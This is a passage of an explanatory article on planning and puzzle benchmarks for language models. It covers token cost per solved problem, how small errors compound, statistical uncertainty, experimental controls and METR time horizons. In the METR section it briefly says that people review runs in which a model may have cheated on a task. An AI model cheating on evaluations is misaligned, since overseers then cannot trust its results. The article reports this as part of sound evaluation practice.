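Tokens per attempt can understate how many tokens an unreliable model uses for each problem it solves. To account for failures, divide the tokens used in all attempts by the number of problems solved. This equals the average tokens per attempt divided by the success rate. o1 used about 300,000 tokens in 30 attempts at Aladdin and produced 14 valid plans, or about 21,400 tokens per valid plan.

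| Model | Spy story | Aladdin | Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 2,500 | 21,400 | 12,000 |
| Claude 3.7 | 2,900 | 28,000 | 75,000 |
| o1-mini | 2,900 | No valid plan | 30,000 |
| GPT-4o | 2,100 | No valid plan | 30,000 |
| Claude 3.5 | 980 | No valid plan | 24,800 |

On the Western, Claude 3.7 used six times as many tokens per valid plan as o1. Even Claude 3.5 used fewer than Claude 3.7, though it succeeded only twice, which is too few for a reliable estimate. The table doesn't rank the models by monetary cost, because token prices differ between models.

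If a checker is available, GPT-4o can start the spy story again after each failed plan. This takes about 2,100 tokens on average, less than half the 5,000 it used with feedback. Each attempt takes 900 tokens, so restarting would use more tokens than feedback only if fewer than 18% of single-prompt plans succeeded (900 ÷ 0.18 = 5,000). GPT-4o's success rate on large maps may well be lower than that, but feedback also takes more tokens there.

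Lowering a model's reasoning setting doesn't always save tokens. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that use software tools, also counts the tokens from failed runs. In one condition, Claude Sonnet 5 used 13,274 tokens per solved task at its low reasoning setting, 9,741 at medium and 11,652 at high. The other model in the comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro, used nearly the same number at every setting.

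The average number of tokens per solved problem can mislead when a set mixes easy and hard problems, because readers may assume that enough attempts would solve any of them. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,000 puzzles that ask who lives in which house. GPT-4o solved 31.7% of them in one attempt, using about 540 tokens per attempt. When it made 128 attempts at each puzzle, at least one was right for only 69.1% of the puzzles, and for only 7% of the largest. If it had had the same chance of solving every puzzle, 128 attempts would have solved practically all of them. More attempts might have solved a few others, but no realistic number of tokens would have been enough for GPT-4o to solve most of the largest puzzles.

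The 128 attempts used about 70,000 tokens per puzzle. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview solved 71.4% in the best of three runs, using about 5,300 tokens per puzzle in each run. On these puzzles, one long attempt used tokens much more efficiently than many short ones.

### Tents on a growing grid

In *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity*, Estermann and Wattenhofer (2025) measured how token use rises with problem size in Tents, a logic puzzle played on a grid with trees in some cells. The player places one tent horizontally or vertically next to each tree, and no two tents may touch, even at a corner. Numbers at the edge of the grid show how many tents belong in each row and column.

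One of their 4 by 4 puzzles has trees at (1,3), (2,2) and (3,1), written as (row, column). The rows must hold 2, 0, 0 and 1 tents, and the columns 1, 1, 0 and 1. The tent in row 4 has to be at (4,1), because the only tree next to that row is at (3,1). That leaves columns 2 and 4 for the two tents in row 1, which completes the puzzle.

The answer to a Tents puzzle is a filled grid, not a sequence of actions, so Tents isn't a planning problem. But its size is easy to define as the number of cells, and an ordinary program can solve the puzzles in time proportional to that number. A model that worked as systematically would also use tokens in proportion to the number of cells.

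Estermann and Wattenhofer gave the puzzles to o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and QwQ-32B-Preview, with one prompt and no tools. They fitted straight lines to the token counts of the successful attempts. For o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, token counts rose roughly in proportion to puzzle size, with very similar slopes, although DeepSeek-R1 used more tokens throughout. QwQ solved too few of the larger puzzles to show a clear trend, and Gemini's reasoning token counts were unknown.

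No model solved a puzzle with more than 100 cells, so the straight lines stop there. When Estermann and Wattenhofer included failed attempts, o3-mini's token count peaked at around 100 cells and then fell, which they call a possible "frustration" effect. The other models' token counts didn't follow this pattern. The Apple team's Hanoi tests showed a similar fall, again most strongly in o3-mini, so it may be specific to that model more than a general response to hard problems.

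o3-mini's token use rose more steeply with puzzle size at higher reasoning effort, a setting the customer chooses. The highest setting let it solve puzzles up to 10 by 10, but it also used more tokens on small puzzles that the lower settings could already solve.

### Tokens per step

Two studies of planning problems also found that token use grew roughly linearly with problem size. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reduced Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, to a single corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other, and a box between them, so the solution is the same move repeated. The study tested corridors of 5 to 100 cells, with 32 attempts at each length.

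| Model | Extra tokens per added cell, correct answers | Extra tokens per added cell, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 30 | 55 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 39 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51 | 86 |

The token counts varied a lot around these lines. Corridor length explained 35% to 62% of the variation among correct answers and at most 25% among wrong ones. o3-mini cut its working short on large Tents grids, but none of these three models did so on long corridors. Their wrong answers tended to be longer and more varied in length, often because the model repeated the same step until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Lin and colleagues also found that o1-preview usually wrote more when it was wrong. Averaging only the successful attempts therefore understates the cost of running a test.

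In the Blocksworld tests by Bohnet and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro used about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the shortest plan, whether the towers got taller or increased in number. This steady rate suggests that the model works through the plan one step at a time. It is also consistent with the structure of these problems, since the towers don't interfere with one another.

In puzzles that require trial and error, token cost follows a different measure of size. Lin and colleagues ran a logic solver on each of their puzzles and counted its conflicts, the moments when it hits a contradiction and has to backtrack. Up to about 20 conflicts, o1-preview used about 400 tokens per conflict. Above 30 conflicts, its token use stopped rising even though the puzzles kept getting harder.

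Some problems take barely more tokens as they grow. *Reasoning about Reasoning* reports that when GPT-5.2 had to find the largest number in a list, its token use levelled off as the list got longer, and it stayed almost perfectly accurate.

In *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), the model's token use kept rising with problem size on other tasks, such as deciding whether a path joins two points in a network. Every spy map involves that kind of task, since the agent needs a route to the gun, the key and the mastermind.

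### When the limit decides the score

A token limit links the success rate to the number of tokens used per solved problem. Suppose a model could solve every problem of a certain size, but half of them take 40,000 tokens and the other half take 80,000. With a limit of 100,000, it solves them all, using 60,000 tokens on average. With a limit of 64,000, it solves only the half that take 40,000 and uses the full 64,000 on each of the others. Its success rate falls to 50%, and it now uses 40,000 + 64,000 = 104,000 tokens per solved problem. The average over successful attempts falls to 40,000, so a chart of only those attempts would show token use falling even though the tokens used per solved problem had risen.

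On Corrêa and colleagues' tasks with random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro used substantially more tokens than on the ordinary ones, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536. Running out of tokens, rather than a lack of ability, may explain some of the 14 tasks it lost there.

Bohnet and colleagues found that wrong answers often used token counts near the top of the range, and they suspect that the model's reasoning had exceeded its token limit. Their figures make this plausible. In the series where the number of goal blocks grows, the towers are five to eight blocks high, so a goal block has on average about 2.75 blocks on top of it. Clearing and placing it takes about 7.5 actions. A problem with 150 goal blocks therefore needs about 1,125 actions, and at 47 tokens per action the reasoning takes about 53,000 tokens before the model writes out the plan. Gemini 3 Pro failed consistently after 150 goal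 blocks in the disguised version of this series.

A higher token limit wouldn't always help. The models that repeated themselves in Monti and colleagues' corridors would probably have kept doing so, and would only have used more tokens before failing. The end of a cut-off answer should usually show whether the model was still making progress.

### Twenty-one puzzles at four levels

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, tested four models on 21 kinds of grid puzzle, including Tents and Sudoku. Each kind came in four levels of difficulty, with five puzzles at each level. Their figures give the cost per solved puzzle for GPT-5 and for Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI:

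| Level | GPT-5: solved | GPT-5: tokens per attempt | GPT-5: tokens per solved puzzle | Kimi K2: solved | Kimi K2: tokens per solved puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 83.8% | 4,150 | 5,000 | 77.1% | 13,700 |
| Easy | 69.5% | 10,200 | 14,600 | 56.2% | 52,900 |
| Normal | 58.1% | 17,300 | 29,700 | 41.0% | 107,000 |
| Hard | 5.7% | 19,900 | 348,000 | 1.0% | 6.4 million |

GPT-5 used nearly five times as many tokens per attempt at the hard level as at the trivial level, and seventy times as many per solved puzzle. At $10 per million tokens, the cost of a solved puzzle rose from 5 cents to about $3.50. The other two models, Qwen 3 235B and DeepSeek V3.2, solved no hard puzzles, so their cost per solved puzzle is undefined at that level.

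Kimi K2 often reached its token limit. On five of the 21 kinds of puzzle, it averaged exactly 65,536 tokens at the hard level, which means that every attempt reached the limit. GPT-5 sometimes used fewer tokens on harder puzzles. It solved all five normal Magnets puzzles with about 14,500 tokens each, then failed all five hard ones after only about 3,400. So neither model's token count is a good guide to how hard these puzzles are.

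All four models failed all five easy Sudokus, although GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 solved all five at the normal level. This suggests a fault in the easy puzzles or their scoring, which would make the token cost at the easy level look too high.

Berdoz and colleagues also measured how much of a model's working contributes to its answer. They used a language model to break the working of three open models on Tents puzzles into separate claims, such as "there is a tree at 3,1", and to link each claim to the earlier ones it followed from. Imagine someone who starts at a random starting claim and follows the links at random until they run out. If the visits concentrate on a few claims, the working is focused. The measure is

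efficiency = (ln *V* − *H*) / (ln *V* − ln *C*)

where *V* is the number of claims in the working, *C* is the number needed to state the solution, and *H* is the entropy of the visits, which measures how evenly they are spread. Visits spread evenly over all *V* claims give an efficiency of 0, and visits spread evenly over only *C* claims give 1. With 100 claims, of which the solution needs 10, and visits spread evenly over 50, the efficiency is (4.61 − 3.91) / (4.61 − 2.30), or about 0.3.

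Efficiency and token count were almost uncorrelated (−0.05) across 85 solved puzzles from 4 by 4 to 7 by 7. The extra tokens went mainly into checking. Models differed in how their efficiency changed with puzzle size, even when they solved every size. Longer answers tended to have a smaller share of correct claims, especially on larger puzzles. The correlation between tokens and that share went from −0.32 at 4 by 4 to −0.77 at 7 by 7. These measurements are rough, since only 75.5% of 200 sampled links were fully correct in a manual check.

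### The price of a search program

Planners that search without a language model can be much faster. On Aladdin, o1 took about 100 seconds per attempt and succeeded in 14 of 30, or about 214 seconds per valid plan. That is roughly 3,600 times as long as the 0.06 seconds taken by Glaive, a planner that doesn't use a language model. o1's version of the story has about twice as many ground actions, but that can't account for such a gap. On the Western, counting o1's failures raises its time from 70 seconds to about 105 per valid plan, while Glaive took 28.41 seconds on a much larger version.

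Corrêa and colleagues ran their planners on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory, and the planners typically solved a task within seconds. DeepSeek-R1, a language model with 671 billion parameters, needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on graphics processors. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time, even when they solve as many tasks as the planners.

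Planners also use computing time on tasks they fail to solve. LAMA failed 30 of the 45 Spanner tasks. If each failure ran for the full half hour, the failures took 15 hours, or an hour for every task it solved. The actual total may be lower, because a planner can run out of memory before it runs out of time. An hour on one processor core still costs little, but a user who needs the other 30 plans would have to give LAMA more time and memory, and it might never find them.

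## What a success curve measures

Success falls as the problem grows on the spy maps, in Aladdin's chains of servants and in the Tower of Hanoi. But each difficulty setting makes different parts of a problem larger, so these curves may not all measure a single planning ability.

### What each knob raises

In the table, causal depth is the number of things a character must obtain or arrange in sequence before the goal becomes possible. Choices per step is the number of legal actions at a given moment.

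| Difficulty knob | Steps to write | Facts to track | Causal depth | Parallel storylines | Choices per step | Prompt length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the spy map | More, in step with the width | Same | Same | One | Same | Grows with the square of the width |
| Servants in a chain (Aladdin) | Two more each | Slightly more | One more order each | One | More people to command | Slightly longer |
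| Adventurers (Western) | About four more each | Place, bite and dose for each | Same | One more each | More characters who can act | Slightly longer |
| Blocks (Blocksworld) | Up to four more each | One more position each | More if the towers get taller | One | More blocks to pick up | A line or two per block |
| Disks (Tower of Hanoi) | Twice as many, plus one | One more position each | One more level each | One | At most three legal moves | Almost the same |
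| Pairs (River Crossing, four-seat boat) | Two more crossings each | Two more positions each | Same | One | More possible boatloads | Almost the same |

Widening the spy map adds steps and lengthens the prompt but changes nothing else, so its success curve mainly measures how long a route a model can write. Each servant added to the Aladdin chain adds only two steps, yet the first extra servant cut o1's success sharply. That drop is better evidence of trouble with causal depth than any result on the spy maps.

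Each of these settings changes more than one column, but a generator could come closer to changing only one. It could draw larger and larger spy maps while keeping the gun, the key and the mastermind near the agent, so that the prompt grew but the plan stayed at about 11 steps. If success still fell, the cause would be the model's trouble finding its way around a long description, rather than the length of the plan.

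### How small mistakes add up

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, regardless of what happened before, and any wrong step makes the plan fail. A plan of *L* steps then succeeds with probability *p*<sup>*L*</sup>. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves this and gives an upper limit of *e*<sup>−*εL*</sup>, where *ε* is the chance of a mistake at each step.

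| Steps right | Success at 10 steps | At 35 steps | At 100 steps | Length at which half the plans succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 17% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 70% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 693 steps |

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time solves nine in ten of the short problems and about a third of the long ones. As with the Tower of Hanoi, a steep fall in the success rate is therefore not by itself evidence that the model's way of planning has broken down.

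The last column uses a formula from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, the length at which it succeeds with probability *s* is about ln *s* / ln *p*. Raising *p* from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9 percentage points on a one-step test, but it makes the plans that a model can complete about ten times as long.

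Sinha and colleagues also showed that success can fall steeply even when a task requires no planning. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. Each turn, they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest model got the first turn right almost every time. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, which had to answer without working anything out first, fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

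Translating a problem into a formal description also gets harder with size, although it needs no planning either. Jiang and colleagues had models do this for sandwich-making problems. With 300 children, Gemini 3 Flash got 80% right and DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 90%. With 1,000 children, neither could finish.

### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that the chance of a mistake stays the same throughout a plan. Sinha and colleagues tested this by replacing a model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, the model was less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so the drop was partly due to length alone. Larger models were no less affected by earlier errors than smaller ones, but reasoning models were largely unaffected.

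Agents that use tools show the same pattern. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the model Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. If a task four times as long were equivalent to four short ones in a row, the model should have completed 33% of the long tasks, but it completed 22%. This is probably because agents tend to stick to a wrong idea once they have formed it. Across all ten models tested, though, average success hardly changed between long tasks (50.5%) and very long ones (52.1%), which a constant error rate can't produce either.

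Problem size and answer length affect success separately. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) asked for Tower of Hanoi moves one at a time, and the error rate per move stayed stable as the number of disks rose. But taller towers take more moves, and a model would need an error rate of about one in 1.4 million to have an even chance of making a million moves without a mistake. No current model is that accurate by itself. The system that completed the task had several copies of a model vote on each move.

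Steps also differ in difficulty. *LEAD* (2026) found that errors in long puzzles cluster on a few hard steps. If a model never fails on 98 steps of a 100-step plan and gets each of the other two right 60% of the time, it completes the plan 36% of the time. A model that gets every step right 99% of the time succeeds about as often. If the plan doubles in length without any new hard steps, the first model still succeeds 36% of the time, but the second succeeds only 13% of the time. On the spy maps, the hard steps might be the turns around obstacles, but nobody can tell from the success rates.

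The formula also assumes that no mistake is ever corrected. If a model makes a mistake on 1% of its steps but corrects nine out of ten of them, its error rate after corrections is 0.1%, and it completes 97% of 35-step plans instead of 70%. A simulator can also catch mistakes. GPT-4o solved the seven-step spy story in 13 of 30 attempts with a single prompt, which corresponds to getting about 89% of its steps right. If a simulator rejected every mistake and let the model try again, the model would need about eight tries to get through seven steps and would almost always finish. With feedback, GPT-4o solved the story in 29 of 30 attempts.

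With 89% accuracy per step, GPT-4o would write a correct 35-step plan from a single prompt less than 2% of the time. Feedback would fix this completely if every mistake were an illegal move, but some mistakes are legal, such as turning back and forth between the gun and the key.

A limit on output length can also make success fall as plans get longer. Suppose a plan takes 1,000 tokens of working per step and the limit is 64,000 tokens. Only plans of up to about 64 steps fit, so success drops from high to zero just past that length. Real token use varies between attempts, which makes the drop more gradual but still steep, much like the effect of accumulating mistakes. Doubling the limit could distinguish the two causes, because answers that had been cut off would start to succeed while ordinary mistakes would remain.

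**Search.** Some problems require search as well as correct steps. If a puzzle has ten early choices, each between two options that look equally good, and only one combination leads to the goal, a model that guesses will succeed about once in 1,024 attempts, even if it never makes an illegal move. If the model tries the combinations instead, each additional choice can double the working it needs. Longer reasoning lets a model search more, as Jiang and colleagues put it, but does not make the problem smaller.

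Counting conceivable states is a poor way to tell which problems are like this, because nearly all of a spy map's conceivable states can never occur.

### How much of a score is luck?

A model that solves 25 of 50 maps has a measured success rate of 50%. Its true rate, the share of such maps it would solve given an endless supply, could be somewhat higher or lower. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. Going about two standard errors to each side gives a range of roughly 36% to 64%.

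This method doesn't work for a perfect score, because it gives a standard error of zero. We can instead estimate how low the true rate could be. A model with a true rate of 89% would solve 30 out of 30 about 3% of the time, so after such a score any true rate above about 89% is plausible. o1's perfect score on the spy story therefore doesn't show that it never fails there.

The same reasoning separates the solid comparisons from the doubtful ones:

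| Comparison | Scores | Could be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on the spy story, without and with feedback | 13 and 29 of 30 | No |
| o1 and GPT-4o on Aladdin | 14 and 0 of 30 | No |
| o1 and Claude 3.7 on the Western | 20 and 6 of 30 | No |
| o1 on the Western and on Aladdin | 20 and 14 of 30 | Yes |
| GPT-5 on competition tasks, ordinary and random names | 205 and 152 of 360 | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same tasks, ordinary and random names | 245 and 231 of 360 | Yes |
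| Gemini 3.1 Pro and the planner Scorpion Maidu | 245 and 234 of 360 | Yes |

The last comparison needs more care because Gemini and the planner were tested on the same tasks. Their scores in the eight domains imply that Gemini solved at least 45 tasks that the planner didn't, and the planner solved at least 34 that Gemini didn't. If each of those 79 tasks had been a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur about a quarter of the time. So the result supports the claim that the two are about equally good, but not that Gemini is better.

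For the growing stories, Wang and Kreminski ran 50 problems at each setting. Near 50%, two scores have to differ by about 20 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so a smaller difference between neighbouring map sizes means little. o1-mini's lead over GPT-4o is much stronger evidence because it persists at every size, and each size adds another 50 maps. Their observation that o1-mini with feedback declined more slowly is weaker, because comparing two slopes takes more data than comparing two levels. Jiang and colleagues' scores of 80% and 90% come from ten problems each, so the true rates could be as low as about 49% and 60%.

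### Controls that make a curve informative

Several features of a test rule out explanations other than bad planning. Each supports one conclusion and leaves others open:

| Control | What it allows researchers to conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Remove unsolvable problems | A score of zero is the model's failure, not the puzzle's | Whether the model can recognise an impossible problem |
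| Disguise the names | Success doesn't depend on familiar words | Whether the model knows the structure |
| Run a search program on the same problems | Whether the problems get hard for every solver or only for language models | Whether the program had enough time and good settings |
| State the token budget and count the cut-off answers | How many failures are due to lack of room | Whether the unfinished answers were on the right track |
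| Accept another answer format, such as a program | Whether the model knows the method but can't write out every step | Whether it recalled the program from memory |
| Use a strict checker | Every success is a real solution | Whether the plan is a good one |
| Repeat the same problem | Whether the model can't solve a problem or solves it unreliably | Why it fails |

Suppose a model solves 30% of the largest spy maps. If a verifier has removed the impossible maps and none of the answers broke off early, the other 70% are wrong plans. The success rate doesn't show why they are wrong, but having the model write a route-finding program for the same maps can. If the program is correct, the model has the right method and makes errors in carrying it out. If its programs fail as often as its plans, the errors probably come from misreading the problem.

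A model that scores 25 out of 50 may solve half of the maps every time and the others never, or it may solve each map half the time. A user with a checker can try again in the second case, but trying again is useless on half the maps in the first. Telling the two cases apart takes several attempts per map, and Wang and Kreminski tested each map only once.

The competition test by Corrêa and colleagues has most of these controls, including disguised names and three search programs. But each model had only one attempt per task and had to write the plan out in full. Apple's Tower of Hanoi experiment put the complete method in the prompt, a control that should be tried more widely. Sinha and colleagues did the same with their dictionary. If a curve looks the same with the method supplied, the model's difficulty is in carrying out the method.

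### From puzzles to real work

The prompt contains every fact about the spy's world, the goal is exact, and every action works as described in the rules. Solving the largest map therefore doesn't show that a model can plan when it doesn't know where the key is, when an action may fail, or when the person giving the order isn't sure what they want. Failing the map doesn't show that the model lacks these abilities either. A model that can't write out 1,023 Hanoi moves might still be good at organising a software project, where it would write a program to produce a list like that.

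METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses tasks closer to real work. They come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR times skilled people on most of them. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR fits a curve of each model's success rate against the time a task takes a person. The model's time horizon is the task length at which this curve reaches 50% success, so it is one point on a success curve that uses human time as the measure of size.

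METR's first measurements showed time horizons doubling about every seven months, as Sinha and colleagues note. GPT-5, which METR added to its results in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that its set of tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR reported that public models were improving quickly at tasks relevant to AI research and becoming harder to measure.

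METR faces many of the same problems as the puzzle researchers, so it runs each task six times, checks whether the model had enough tokens, and has people review runs in which the model may have cheated. Unlike the puzzle curves, the repeated runs show how consistently a model succeeds on each task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been an independent coin toss, GPT-5 would have succeeded all six times on only about one task in 64. So failures on these tasks are mostly not random slips, and the simple formula with one *p* for every step doesn't describe them.

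METR also defines length more strictly, and doesn't count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could do one each. By that standard, turning up most of the puzzle knobs doesn't make a task longer. The Tower of Hanoi can be split too. Halfway through, all the disks except the largest are on the spare peg, so two people could each write half of the solution, and each half can be divided again. The adventurers' errands in the Western are also separate, apart from the count of doses. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a problem that nobody could have known about before.

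Its scale of human task times is uneven and uncertain. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks which take people half an hour are hardly more difficult for AIs than those which take two minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. Human times for the longest tasks are also uncertain, because METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the set it introduced in January, and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but would change the doubling time by less than 10%.

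METR's tasks are still tidier than most jobs. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons on METR's scale with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the work their staff give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizons on METR's scale were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam had to estimate the METR figures from the models' scores on another index. Some of the staff's tasks may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses, because nobody in a company removes the unsolvable problems beforehand.

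The gap is widest where success is hard to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. By contrast, a program can check every answer to a generated planning problem, which makes these problems as convenient for training as for testing. A developer could take a public generator and checker, such as Wang and Kreminski's, and train a model on millions of spy maps until its curve stayed near the top. The model might learn nothing else, much as the small model that Belcamino and colleagues trained on ten planning domains failed completely on two others.

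Comparing the same models' scores on generated problems and on long real tasks would directly test whether the problems predict performance on those tasks. Neither Wang and Kreminski nor METR does this. A simple correlation would be misleading, because newer models are better at almost everything. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and o1 would probably rank in the same order on both tests, even if the problems measured nothing specific to planning.

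Models of a similar age, such as o1 and Claude 3.7, would make a better comparison. These two were almost level on Aladdin, but o1 was far ahead on the Western. If the Western measures a general ability to handle clashing plans, o1 should also beat Claude 3.7 on real tasks in which several people want incompatible things, and by more than it does on ordinary programming. If it doesn't, the gap on the Western probably came from the story's unusual definition of a failed action.
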